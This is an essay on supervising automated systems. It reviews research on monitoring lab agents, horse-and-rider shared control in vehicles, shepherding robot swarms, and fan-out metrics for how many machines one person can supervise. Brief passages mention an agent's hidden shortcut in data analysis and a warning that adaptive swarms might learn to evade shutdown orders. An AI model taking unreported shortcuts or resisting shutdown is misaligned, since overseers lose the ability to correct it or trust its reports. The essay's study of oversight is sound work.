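The lead researcher showed them a quick check for live monitoring. An agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so a plot of the two should show one moving forward as the other moves back. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong and there is no point in continuing.

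The check can't catch everything. Python numbers the first item in a list 0 and MATLAB numbers it 1, so an agent that moves data between the two can shift every label by one video frame. The legs still alternate on the plot, so the error is easy to miss. Because the team examined its agents after they had run, the example is better evidence of what a supervisor should look at than of whether a person can step in quickly enough.

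People steering an agent had to decide how much of the method to put in the instructions. Detailed instructions might give away the solution, so success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. Sparse instructions left the agent to work out the method, which exposed its mistaken assumptions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones. Giving away the solution is only a problem in a test, but a scientist who has to spell out every step gains less from delegating the task.

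These observations are detailed, but they don't measure how often oversight succeeds. The team's job was to find agents' mistakes, and it had the expertise to recognise them. A user with less time or knowledge would probably have accepted the answer about the flies.

### Matching remedies to steps

Alarms and automatic checks help people notice problems. Bainbridge recommended alarms for any rare event that needs a quick response, and wanted automation to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse. The vigilance experiments are good evidence that people need this help, but too many flashing lights confuse them, and an automatic check finds only the problems somebody thought to check for. If anyone had anticipated the agent's shortcut, the laboratory could have required a separate average for every fly, which would have exposed the shortcut immediately.

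Better displays mainly help with diagnosis. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation examples to argue that crews need to see what the automation is doing even when it works as designed. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it, but they haven't tested the idea. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign in their 18 experiments that better displays reduced the harm from a breakdown, though they had too few experiments to rule it out. Bainbridge also warned that a display that makes everything easy might teach an operator less about the process, because people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning.

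Practice prepares people to decide and act, and keeps the knowledge they need for diagnosis fresh. Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has imagined, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this to the whole field, arguing that training, procedures and automation work only because people vary what they do, though the field tends to treat that variation as a defect.

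The argument for practice is stronger than the evidence for it. Experienced operators control a process better than beginners, but that doesn't show how much practice would preserve their skill. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis let people experience the automation's failures during training.

A designer can also ask the user for fewer decisions and time the requests better. Passi and Singh want agents to pause where a mistake would have serious consequences and give the user enough information to judge the next step. This would save attention for the decisions that need it, but again they have not tested the idea. Bainbridge's examples suggest that the details matter. In one study, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer's. In another, an autopilot improved performance in a busy simulated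 cockpit, but people did better without it when they had only one thing to control. The horse-and-rider model avoids some of these timing problems by keeping the person involved throughout.

None of this helps if the process fails faster than the operator can respond. Bainbridge thought a manual shutdown was acceptable when the process could safely run for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. With less time, thoroughly rehearsed responses might gain the operator a little more. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She said engineers shouldn't build the process if they couldn't provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

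## Horse and rider: sharing control by degrees

*The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) proposed modelling the relationship between people and automated vehicles on that between a rider and a horse. A cyclist in a crowded park has to stop to read a map, but a rider can read one on the move because the horse avoids trees and people by itself and the rider can feel where it is going through the seat and reins. Most of the team worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, and they had airliners in mind, where automation did most of the flying while the pilots watched displays. On some aircraft the control sticks were simple sprung levers, so a pilot holding one couldn't feel what the automation or the other pilot was doing. The H-metaphor (H for horse) would keep the person physically involved in controlling the vehicle without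 making them steer all the time, which should also reduce the loss of attention that comes with monitoring.

### What carries over from the horse

Like a horse, the vehicle should sense and avoid obstacles by itself. It should act more cautiously when its route is unclear, and bring itself to a safe state if nobody directs it. It should also detect how engaged the person is and adjust its behaviour. Person and vehicle act through the same control, a stick or steering wheel with motors in it, so each can respond to the force the other applies. Engineers use the word "haptic" for communication through touch and force. The vehicle should depart from the person's wishes only for a good reason, and the person should be able to feel both the danger and the vehicle's intended response.

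Flemisch and colleagues did not want a temperamental vehicle, or one that routinely operates without a person. They treated the breaking of young horses mainly as a guide to developing and testing a vehicle in stages, and left a long-term bond between driver and vehicle for later. They acknowledged that riding takes substantial training and that horses need watching even on routine outings. They thought it premature to expect a machine as intelligent as a horse. But horses cross dangerous ground safely with limited general intelligence, so engineers might make considerable progress by focusing on the few situations that matter most for immediate safety.

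The metaphor covers only what the vehicle does in the near future, so somebody still has to do the planning that Sheridan described. In *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*, Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues applied the metaphor to aircraft and left longer-term planning to a separate system, since a horse doesn't worry about where its rider needs to be in several hours. They deliberately did not let pilots program long sequences of actions, because they wanted pilots to be physically involved at regular intervals throughout the flight.

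### Three settings of the rein

The H-mode is a working version of the metaphor. Its settings differ in how much of the steering the automation does.

In tight rein, the person steers. The aircraft design sends no manoeuvring force to the stick unless the automation detects an imminent conflict, such as another aircraft in the way. *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) describes a car prototype at the German Aerospace Center that gave slightly more help. A weak force kept the car in its lane, and another resisted the driver if she exceeded the speed limit.

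In loose rein, the automation does most of the steering while the person keeps a hand on the control, feeling the automation's commands and adjusting them. An early commercial lane-keeping assistant worked similarly, supplying about 80% of the force needed to stay on the road while the driver supplied the rest. In the aircraft design, a pilot following another aircraft can change the distance between them by pressing lightly on the speed lever.

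Under secured rein, the driver can hand over the driving for a while and take it back, for example when the automation reaches its limits. Herzberger, Usai and colleagues (2022), in *Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures*, equate it with highly automated driving, a label the 2008 paper had given to loose rein. In their simulator, the car displayed the manoeuvres it could perform at this level of automation. The driver chose one by pushing, twisting or stroking the steering wheel, and could cancel it with the opposite gesture. These gestures were requests to the automation and did not steer the car directly.

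A pilot moves from loose to tight rein by gripping the stick firmly. To return to loose rein, she steers the aircraft to indicate the manoeuvre she wants, then relaxes her hand or signals "yes". For example, she points the aircraft at the place where it has to circle before landing, the automation highlights the standard circling procedure on the display, and she accepts it. The automation can also prompt her to take over when it is uncertain.

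Some changes require the pilot to act. On the approach to a runway, she must decide at a certain height whether it is safe to land. If she gives no input there, the aircraft breaks off the landing and flies a missed approach.

### A box in the road

Suppose a car in loose rein approaches a large box in its lane, just before the top of a hill. The automation starts to steer left around it because its sensors detect no oncoming traffic. The driver has noticed headlights beyond the hill and wants to pass on the right, over the hard shoulder.

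A simplified calculation shows what happens if the car merely combines their efforts. Treat the driver and the automation as two springs attached to the steering wheel, each pulling it towards a chosen angle. The wheel settles at the average of the two angles, weighted by the stiffness of the springs:

θ = (k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂) / (k₁ + k₂)

Here θ₁ and k₁ are the driver's angle and stiffness, and θ₂ and k₂ are the automation's. Suppose the driver steers for 10° right and the automation for 10° left. If the automation is four times as stiff, the wheel settles at 6° left. She feels it turning the wrong way and stiffens her arms until her stiffness matches the automation's. This brings the wheel to 0°, and the car heads straight for the box, which either plan alone would have avoided.

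Shared control therefore needs a rule for deciding whether the human or the automation prevails, which engineers call arbitration. In the aircraft design, the firm grip would put the vehicle into tight rein. Once the pilot has shown a clear and informed intention to continue, the automation may resist less or not at all. In the driving example, if the automation's stiffness dropped to a quarter of the driver's, the wheel would move to 6° right, and she would pass the box on the side she chose.

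Goodrich and colleagues give the person final authority because automation can misjudge what it senses and might not be able to tell an empty bag from a lump of concrete. The driver would also prevail if she had mistaken a reflection for headlights, though the resistance would at least have warned her that the automation was steering in a different direction.

If she had been reading in secured rein, with her hands off the wheel, she would not have felt any disagreement. If there was time, the car could have offered her a choice of sides. Otherwise, it would have had to act alone.

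### What the prototypes showed

In the 2008 car experiment, ten people steered a moving simulator with a sidestick along a winding 3.5-kilometre road. Each drove by hand, in tight rein, in loose rein and with full automation, while doing visual search tasks on a separate screen. They completed an average of 6.6 search tasks when driving by hand and 35.2 with full automation. As automation increased, they reported less effort and the car stayed closer to its line.

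At the end, the automation failed in a curve and a sound warned the driver to take over. All five drivers with full automation left the road, while all five in loose rein stayed on it, although some briefly crossed into the opposite lane. If the setting had made no difference, the chance that the five who left the road would be exactly the five with full automation is 1 in 252, so this small experiment is reasonable evidence of a difference in that situation. But the drivers with full automation had been allowed to take their hands off the stick, so we can't tell whether loose rein helped because drivers felt the automation's steering or simply because they were holding the stick. Flemisch and colleagues also called the results preliminary and had not yet analysed them statistically.

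Participants had rated full automation highly before the failure. How much a driver likes a system may therefore be a poor guide to how well she can recover when it fails.

The work that led to the aircraft design tested communication more than safety. Participants moved a simulated vehicle forwards and backwards behind another, while a researcher using a second, linked stick acted as the automation. Participants generally understood the vibrations, pushes and changes of rein as the designers intended. Goodrich and colleagues gave no performance figures and planned simulator studies of workload, awareness and the effects of aircraft motion.

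Herzberger and colleagues tested the steering gestures on 26 people in a stationary simulator. In every condition, more than 75% of driving situations ended as they should have. Participants preferred both manual driving and high automation to partial automation, in which they had to use the wheel for both steering and gestures. Some pushed the wheel too gently to trigger a gesture and slowly changed lanes by hand instead, presumably expecting the car to do it.

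Other projects have taken up the metaphor. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* describes a design in which the steering system acts as the rein, and driver and automation are meant to monitor each other. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* covers both the H-mode and a system for delegating whole manoeuvres, and reports good performance and acceptance in pilot studies. These are encouraging signs that people can learn to drive this way, but most of the evidence comes from short simulator sessions.

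### Sharing control or taking turns

Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control, in which person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, in which they take turns. The same automation can be used to trade control of a car's speed, as in adaptive cruise control, or to share it, as with a pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot as the car gets too close to the one ahead.

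Three Dutch researchers debated shared and traded control in front of their students for ten years and published their arguments in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). David Abbink defended shared control. He argued that traded control works in aviation because airlines select and train pilots carefully and pilots usually have more time to respond than drivers do. He concluded that a driver who is legally responsible for the car should keep feeling what the automation is doing and be able to correct it without switching it off. His main evidence on failures was the experiment in which the drivers using full automation left the road. He described that failure as silent, but according to the original paper a warning sounded.

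Joost de Winter replied that a sensor failure just before a curve is very rare, and that shared control brings little benefit the rest of the time. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 8.7 centimetres from the centre of their lane when steering by hand and 7.4 with shared control. They also drove faster with the assistance, at 113.3 kilometres an hour instead of 105.7, which could cancel the gain in safety. If lane-keeping is the aim, automation already does it better than people. De Winter pointed out that the forces can be too weak to feel when the driver is already following the automation's path, so she may not know whether it is on.

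He also objected to the horse metaphor, because it doesn't tell engineers how to build such a vehicle and because riding is difficult and dangerous, with possibly the worst record of injury and death of any recreational activity. Flemisch and colleagues had conceded the difficulty in 2003. The danger seems a weaker objection, since they proposed copying the communication between horse and rider, not the horse's temperament.

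De Winter's strongest evidence came from simulated emergencies in which drivers had to avoid a pedestrian. Automatic steering either worked alone or shared the wheel with them. From the results, he calculated how many collisions to expect in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly 99% of the time and into oncoming traffic otherwise. There would be 10 with automation alone, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance. The shared systems did worse because they still needed the driver to steer correctly.

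Abbink wanted to leave emergency systems out of the comparison because they step in only at the last moment, when a person can no longer respond in time. De Winter accused him of excluding an inconvenient counterexample. Both have a point. The result is a good reason not to require a driver's help in the last second before a collision, as Bainbridge had already argued for fast failures in factories, but we can infer little from it about ordinary driving. A car could combine shared steering with automatic evasion, but engineers would still have to decide who has final control when the two overlap.

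Bastiaan Petermeijer, the third author, thought both colleagues had chosen their evidence selectively. He cited a test-track study in which the automation steered uncomfortably close to a parked car. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With shared control, they could steer away while it stayed on, but had to push against it. Drivers probably found both annoying, but they preferred shared control in those conditions.

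The three concluded that the choice between traded and shared control depends on how complex the surroundings are and how much warning the driver can get. Traded control suits simple, structured roads, especially if the car can bring itself to safety. Mercedes-Benz, for example, limited its automation to certain motorway sections at up to 60 kilometres an hour so that it could ask the driver to take over ten seconds in advance, or about 170 metres at that speed. Shared control suits busier surroundings where the automation may fail without notice. In the most complex surroundings, such as a crowded city centre, the person should drive by hand.

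De Winter and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of performance against complexity, but the curves are hypothetical. Few experiments had compared sharing and trading directly. Better automation would also make trading safe on more roads.

### Robots as working animals

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made a broader case for comparing robots with animals in *The New Breed* (2021). People have long used animals for work, war and company because animals can do things that people can't. Darling argues that comparing robots with humans encourages us to see them as replacements, whereas comparing them with animals draws attention to how their abilities can complement ours. Animals also act on their own and sometimes hurt people, and societies have found ways to hold owners responsible without treating the animal as a person. For a supervisor, this suggests using a machine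 for what it does well and keeping a person answerable for it.

The comparison is weaker where the maker keeps control of the machine. A breeder can't change how a horse behaves after selling it, but a manufacturer can alter thousands of robots overnight with a software update. After an update, a robot might no longer behave as its owner had learned to expect, and it would be unfair to hold her solely responsible for the result. Animals are also a poor guide to programs that write and argue fluently, because people ask AI agents to explain their actions and don't expect that of a horse.

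### Steering without reins

A coding agent has no equivalent of reins. Even if its log records each step as it happens, the developer has to read it, whereas a rider can feel what the horse is doing while looking elsewhere. Force also has a direction, which makes it a quick way to communicate about movement, but it wouldn't help a developer tell an agent which of two database designs to choose.

Most supervision of software agents is traded control under the definition de Winter and colleagues use. For control to be shared, they require person and machine to act together on a task that either could do alone, so warnings and suggestions don't count. A code editor that proposes the rest of a line as the programmer types comes closer, since both are writing the same text and she can reject a proposal by typing something else. This continuous exchange is lost when agents work on longer tasks.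 That may not matter much for unreleased code, since taking turns works best when there is time to take over.

The aircraft's rule for landing is easier to transfer, because it doesn't depend on feel. The clinic's agent could wait for the developer's approval before sending its first reminders to real patients, and leave the reminders unsent if she doesn't respond. Under Sheridan's level 6, by contrast, the machine goes ahead if the person is silent. But the landing rule needs a safe alternative and an unmistakable moment to apply it. An aircraft can measure its height and climb away, whereas an agent halfway through moving patient records to a new database may have no safe place to stop. The developer would therefore need to require approval before the move begins.

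## Herding: steering a group through its own tendencies

Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *Out of Control* (1994) that people can guide a swarm only as a shepherd drives a herd. By a swarm he meant any large collection of members that follow their own rules and influence one another, with nobody in charge. Such a system can have thousands of members, with no equivalent of the reins through which a rider guides a single horse and feels its movements. A shepherd applies force at the few points where it has a large effect, and uses the animals' own tendencies for a new purpose. Because sheep fear wolves and a dog wants to chase sheep, a shepherd with a dog can gather a flock without directing any single animal.

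### What a swarm offers and what it costs

Kelly contrasted swarms with clocks, whose parts act one after another in a fixed order. A clockwork system can adjust only to changes its designer planned for, while a swarm can adjust to new ones because some of its parts can die or change while the whole carries on. A swarm is also resilient, because so many members work in parallel that the loss of a few hardly matters. Kelly added that swarms can evolve, grow without a fixed limit and produce things nobody expected.

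Kelly acknowledged that swarms waste effort through duplication, and that complex ones take time to settle down before they are useful. Their behaviour is hard to predict and often impossible to trace to a cause, since every member affects the others. Such surprises are fun in a video game but would be a national emergency in air traffic control. Kelly therefore recommended clockwork for jobs that demand the most control and swarms for those that demand the most adaptability, and expected most jobs to need a mixture. He also bet that people who build autonomous robots would give up some adaptability to stop the robots going off on their own.

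Kelly calls swarms uncontrollable, meaning that no authority can determine what they do. Driving a herd is a form of control in the sense used earlier, because the shepherd intervenes as the animals move, to stop them scattering or going the wrong way.

Kelly's argument for resilience depends on members failing independently. Suppose each of 100 survey drones has a 5% chance of failing on a flight. If the failures are independent, the operator will usually lose about five drones, and the rest can finish the survey. But if all 100 run the same software and one kind of weather makes it crash, there may be a 5% chance of losing every drone. The average loss is the same in both cases, but spare drones help only in the first. Kelly recognised a related weakness in the Internet of the time. Its 17 million computers would not all go down together, but worms could spread among them.

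Kirkus Reviews called the book rewarding and found it a convincing preview of the future of technology, but complained that its organisation often seemed as uncontrolled as the processes Kelly described. Kelly supports his shepherd analogy with other analogies, to economies and minds. The shepherd passage doesn't explain how a shepherd finds the right place to push, or when a herd will fail to respond. Kelly thought people could build and improve a swarm without understanding it, much as they grow tomatoes without knowing how a tomato's cells work. He added that they would still be responsible for the swarm, so understanding it would help.

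*Adaptive Collective Systems: Herding Black Sheep* (Anderson, Bredeche and colleagues, 2013) puts more weight on understanding. One of its examples is an imagined group of robots that mine ore on the seabed and change their behaviour as they learn about a place their designers knew little about. The owner wants as much ore as possible, but a robot trying a new method may collect less for a while. In the book's view, a good shepherd drives the herd towards the goal but lets some black sheep wander, because they may discover something the others need.

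They also gave an example of choosing where to intervene. Police who want to shut down a cannabis business can easily arrest street sellers, but others soon replace them. The head of the business is hard to catch. The electricians who wire the growing rooms may be a better target, since production depends on them and their skills are hard to replace. Someone who knew only that the business was a network would have no reason to think of the electricians.

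### When to collect and when to drive

Researchers have worked out in some detail where to push a flock of sheep. *Steering herds away from dangers in dynamic environments* reports that a single dog can herd more than 80 sheep by exploiting their habit of bunching together and fleeing as a group. Computer models typically needed several shepherds for more than 40 animals, but Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014), in *Solving the shepherding problem*, proposed simple rules that let one simulated dog manage larger flocks.

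In their model, a sheep more than 65 metres from the dog grazes, staying mostly where it is. Once the dog is closer, the sheep chooses its direction at each step by adding up several influences:

direction = 1.05 × (towards its neighbours) + 1 × (away from the dog) + 2 × (away from any sheep within 2 metres) + 0.5 × (its previous direction) + 0.3 × (a random direction)

The sheep then moves one metre that way. Each number is the typical strength of one influence. Attraction to neighbours is slightly stronger than fear of the dog because real sheep tend to bunch together when a dog approaches, rather than scatter at once.

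These rules explain why pushing from behind works. When a stray is between the dog and the flock, its fear of the dog and its attraction to the other sheep both send it back to the flock. Among sheep that are already together, the attractions largely cancel out because animals on opposite sides are drawn towards each other, but fear of the dog pushes them all in roughly the same direction, so the flock moves as a whole.

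The dog has to choose between collecting strays and driving the flock. It measures how far each sheep is from the flock's centre and compares the largest distance with a threshold:

f(N) = r_a × N^(2/3)

Here N is the number of sheep and r_a is the distance at which they start to push each other away, typically 2 metres. For 50 sheep, the threshold is 2 × 50^(2/3), or about 27 metres. If the furthest sheep is 35 metres from the centre, the dog heads for a point just behind that sheep, on the side away from the flock, and its approach pushes the sheep inwards. Once every sheep is within 27 metres of the centre, the dog heads for a point behind the flock, opposite the target, and drives the flock forward. If another sheep drifts out too far, the dog goes back to collecting. In either case, it stops whenever it comes within 6 metres of any sheep, because getting too close can split the flock.

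The threshold grows more slowly than the number of sheep. With eight times as many sheep, or 400, it would be four times as large, about 109 metres. The radius of a perfectly round flock would grow even more slowly, with the square root of N, so the threshold's higher power of N allows for a flock that is stretched or lopsided.

The simulated dog weaves from side to side behind the flock, as working dogs do, although nobody programmed it to. It weaves because sheep drift out on one side and then the other, and it keeps switching between collecting them and driving the flock.

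Strömbom and colleagues compared the simulation with satellite tracking of 46 merino sheep and a farm dog that had been told to bring them home, with little further guidance. The real and simulated dogs spent similar shares of their time collecting and driving, and both were most often about 10 metres from the flock's centre. The match is encouraging, but it comes from three trials with one flock and one dog, and the researchers had adjusted the model to resemble real animals, for example by reducing r_a to 1 metre, which would put the threshold for 46 sheep at about 13 metres. The comparison shows that these rules can produce realistic herding, though a dog may use different ones.

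The rules always worked in simulation if each sheep responded to at least 53% of the others. If the sheep responded to far fewer, the flock could split into stable groups, and success became rare. For such flocks, Strömbom and colleagues had the dog deal with only the 20 nearest sheep at a time. The dog brought in all 201 sheep in 56 of 100 runs. In the failures they describe, it got stuck between clusters and could not finish collecting any of them. They suggested that someone could free a real dog or a robot with an instruction, so even a largely automatic shepherd might need a person to notice when it is stuck.

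### Droving, mustering and driving

In *Emergent Strategies for Shepherding a Flock*, Ranganathan, Guo and colleagues (2022) gave their simulated shepherd goals instead of rules for moving. The shepherd had to bring the herd closer to a target, keep the herd compact, and stay behind it on the line to the target. At each step, the computer searched for the movement that best balanced these goals.

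The pattern that emerged depended on the herd's size and the shepherd's speed relative to the herd's. A fast shepherd with a small herd swept back and forth behind it, which Ranganathan and colleagues call droving and which looks much like the weaving in the 2014 model. A slower shepherd had to circle the herd to hold it together, which they call mustering. Larger herds also required mustering, because the shepherd had further to go around them. When the herd was too large to circle, the shepherd moved inside it and pushed from within. They call this driving, although Strömbom and colleagues use the word for pushing from behind.

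Mustering moved the herd much more slowly than the other patterns, because the shepherd spent so much effort keeping the animals together. No pattern worked if the herd was large enough or its members were much faster than the shepherd. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (2026) describes a critical density below which a group also becomes harder to herd.

These results make Kelly's claim more precise. A shepherd can have a good deal of control over where a herd goes, but only within limits of size, speed and density. A supervisor might take the shepherd's constant circling as a warning that the herd is close to one of these limits.

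### Farmer, dog and sheep

The models above combine the shepherd and the dog into one agent, but on a farm the person who wants the sheep moved usually has a dog chase them. Abbass and Hunjet (2021) use this division of labour in *Smart Shepherding* to model how people direct swarms of robots. A person takes the farmer's place, one or a few capable machines act as sheepdogs, and many simpler machines are the sheep.

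| Tier | What it knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | The purpose of the work and the conflicts between its goals | Divides the work into tasks and gives commands, but can't keep up with the sheep |
| Sheepdog | What each command means and how the sheep react; not necessarily the overall purpose | Outruns the sheep and positions itself to influence them |
| Sheep | What the dog and the nearby sheep are doing; not what the dog or the farmer intends | Responds to the dog and to other sheep |

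Sheep can run at 40 kilometres an hour and dogs at up to 50. A farmer couldn't keep up with either for long, but can judge whether moving the flock quickly is worth the stress it causes. The farmer's commands resemble the plays that Miller and Parasuraman proposed for drones, because one word sets off a sequence the dog already knows.

Abbass and Hunjet see an advantage in keeping the sheep ignorant, because an enemy who intercepted one signal to a robot swarm couldn't work out the mission from it. But ignorant sheep can't correct a mistake. A worker who knows why a delivery is urgent may point out that the address is wrong, but a flock will follow the dog's pressure through the wrong gate as readily as the right one. The dog might not notice either, if it knows only the command. The farmer has to catch such mistakes, so he needs to see where the flock is going as well as whether the dog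 obeyed.

The farmer is accountable for the whole job. Abbass and Hunjet include the flock's welfare in that responsibility, because they think a shepherd should guide the group kindly and responsibly. For a robot swarm, that could mean avoiding collisions and not draining the robots' batteries. They also point out that a farmer who doesn't know what a dog can do can't know what to expect from a command, so they define a vocabulary of actions and tactics for people and machines to share. Their design would also allow software to take over the farmer's planning. The obvious person to hold responsible would then be whoever gave the software its mission, but that person would know less about the flock than a farmer in the field.

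Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, tested whether dividing the work between farmer and dog helps. They asked 24 people to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen in virtual reality, with 90 seconds for each attempt. In one version, participants steered a robot dog with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons that told it to circle left or right, drive the flock towards the pen, or stop, and the software worked out the path. Participants penned an average of 20 animals with commands and 10 by steering, and reported a lower workload with commands. Less cohesive flocks often split, and participants penned fewer of their animals.

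This is good evidence for leaving the dog's movements to the dog, at least in a short game on flat ground, but weaker evidence that the farmer was needed. The software had the positions of the pen and every animal, and Yadav and colleagues didn't include a version in which the dog worked alone. The 2014 algorithm switches between collecting and driving without a person's help.

The participants' comments suggest where a person might still be useful. Ten of the 24 preferred steering to giving commands, and 14 wanted some combination of the two. One wanted to adjust the dog's path because it sometimes circled too close to the flock. Another wanted extra dogs to send after groups that had split off. The fixed commands didn't cover these cases, so a person could help, much as an instruction could free the dog stuck between two clusters.

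### When the group stops behaving like a flock

Herding requires members whose responses the shepherd can predict. Some animals are predictable enough for a machine to herd. *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach* (Long, Sammut and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that began in the late 1990s, in which a robot guided a flock of ducks to a chosen place. The researchers picked ducks because sheep were inconveniently large.

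Small errors in direction can still make a flock hard to herd. In another study that Long and colleagues review, simulated sheep fled at a slight angle instead of directly away from the shepherd. Once the standard deviation of that angle reached 8 degrees, the shepherd struggled to bring them to the target. A sheep running 50 metres at 8 degrees off course ends up only about 7 metres to one side, but the sheep stray in different directions, so the shepherd has to keep gathering them. Differences in speed caused less trouble, unless the slowest sheep was much slower than the average.

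The responses also have to stay the same over time. Animals that flee from a robot at first may get used to it and stop fleeing. Others may follow it, or chase it as seabirds chase drones. *Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem* (Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud, 2026) simulated groups of 46 in which some members fled from the shepherd and others followed it. Herding succeeded only if every member fled, because followers kept the shepherd from holding its position behind the group, while leading left behind any members that didn't follow and so worked only if all of them did.

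Their remedy was to lead when possible and herd when necessary. The shepherd checks whether the nearest animal is coming closer or moving away. If it is coming closer, the shepherd heads straight for the target for as long as anything follows, then goes back and herds the others. This method delivered every animal within the time limit, whatever the proportion of followers, and the shepherd didn't need to know that proportion in advance.

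The method also worked when each animal had a fixed chance, at each step, of switching between fleeing and following. It remained reliable up to a chance of about 1%, at which some animal in a group of 46 switches roughly every second step. Above that, the shepherd began to run out of time. Without a time limit, it succeeded even when each animal switched every other step on average, though a few runs took far longer than the rest.

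Strömbom and colleagues suggest that the combined method could also be kinder, since herding works through fear and can cause stress and injury. They hope it will help with animals that get used to robots. Their results come entirely from simulation, and every simulated animal either fled or followed, so they don't fully test this hope. An animal that has lost its fear of a robot may ignore it, in which case neither method would work.

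Herding is harder if members act strategically. Abbass and Hunjet assume that the group is at least receptive to guidance. In the 2026 simulation, the animals changed at random, so they were as likely to start cooperating as to stop, whereas an opponent would choose the changes that hindered the shepherd most. Under the 2014 rules, for example, the dog stops whenever a sheep comes within 6 metres. The simulated sheep can't discover this, because their rules never change, but a sheep that did could hold the dog in place by standing next to it.

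Anderson and colleagues were concerned about systems that do change their own rules. They warned that a group that adapts to survive might find ways to disobey an order to shut down. Their clearest examples are biological, such as bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. These are better evidence that a group can become resistant to control than that an artificial swarm is likely to. But the warning does conflict with Kelly's advice, because he recommended swarms for their ability to adapt, and a swarm that adapts to its shepherd may become harder to herd.

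Engineers can avoid some of these problems by deciding how a robot will respond to its shepherd. But they could often send the robot commands directly, so herding has to offer some other advantage. One is that the robots can be simpler, because they need little computing power or communication. Strömbom and colleagues proposed in 2014 that herding would be a simpler way to bring a group of robots back to base than giving the group leaders to follow.

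Yadav and colleagues are more interested in groups that nobody can program, such as birds near a runway. Even there, herding isn't the usual approach. Airports mainly remove food, water and shelter or block the birds' access, and chase birds off only in particular circumstances. Like a fence around a field, removing resources and blocking access don't depend on how the animals react to being chased.

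## How many machines one person can supervise

Suppose a robot works well for 12 minutes after each instruction and then needs 3 minutes of its supervisor's attention. While it works, she can attend to four other robots for 3 minutes each, so she can keep five going. If each robot needs 6 minutes of attention, she can attend to only two others in that time, so she can keep three going.

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can supervise effectively at once. A machine's neglect time (NT) is how long it works acceptably without attention, and its interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes:

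fan-out = NT / IT + 1

The division gives the number of other machines the supervisor can attend to, and the 1 is the machine she started with.

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, from the share of the supervisor's time that each robot takes. A robot that needs 3 minutes in every 15 takes a fifth of that time, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction, or five. Olsen and Goodrich expected a robot's performance to decline the longer its supervisor ignores it. Neglect time ends when performance drops below an acceptable minimum, so a supervisor who sets a higher minimum will get a lower fan-out from the same robot.

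A long neglect time isn't always useful. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the work also takes longer. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might run alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take so long that fan-out falls.

### Robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea with simulated robots in 2004. Eight people at a time raced for cash prizes to find ten targets in a maze, each with 18 robots available. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle. Others bounced off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends, and the most capable could see nearby obstacles and plan a way around them. Olsen and Wood estimated fan-out from the average number of active robots.

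| Type of robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a way round | 5.11 | 9.09 |

The number of robots one person could use depended heavily on the surroundings as well as the robot. One person could use nine planning robots in the more open maze, nearly twice as many as in the denser one.

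Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a supervisor, by placing a robot at random and timing how long it made progress. The results were too high, because people redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and often gave robots shorter tasks when they didn't trust them with longer ones. Olsen and Wood got better results by measuring the time from one command until the robot either stopped making progress or received another command.

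Olsen and Wood couldn't observe interaction time directly because much of it is thinking, so they calculated it from fan-out and the robots' active time. All three types of robot had the same controls, so interaction time should have been about the same for each, and in these two tests it was. But when they made the bouncing robots five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and the calculated interaction time fell by more than a quarter. Olsen and Wood explained that people with fewer active robots spend less time monitoring and switching between them. By the same reasoning, adding a fifth robot increases the time a person must spend on each of the other four, but the formula treats interaction time as fixed.

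### Waiting for attention

The formula also assumes that the machines need attention one at a time. If a lost radio link stops all five robots at once and each needs 3 minutes of help, the last one waits 12 minutes and the average wait is 6. Even without linked failures, five robots would keep the supervisor busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seventy per cent of each 15-minute cycle is 10.5 minutes, which is enough to help three robots.

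A machine may also wait because nobody has noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added both kinds of waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the first example waits an average of 3 minutes, fan-out is 12 / 6 + 1, or three. The wait reduces fan-out as much as doubling the interaction time did.

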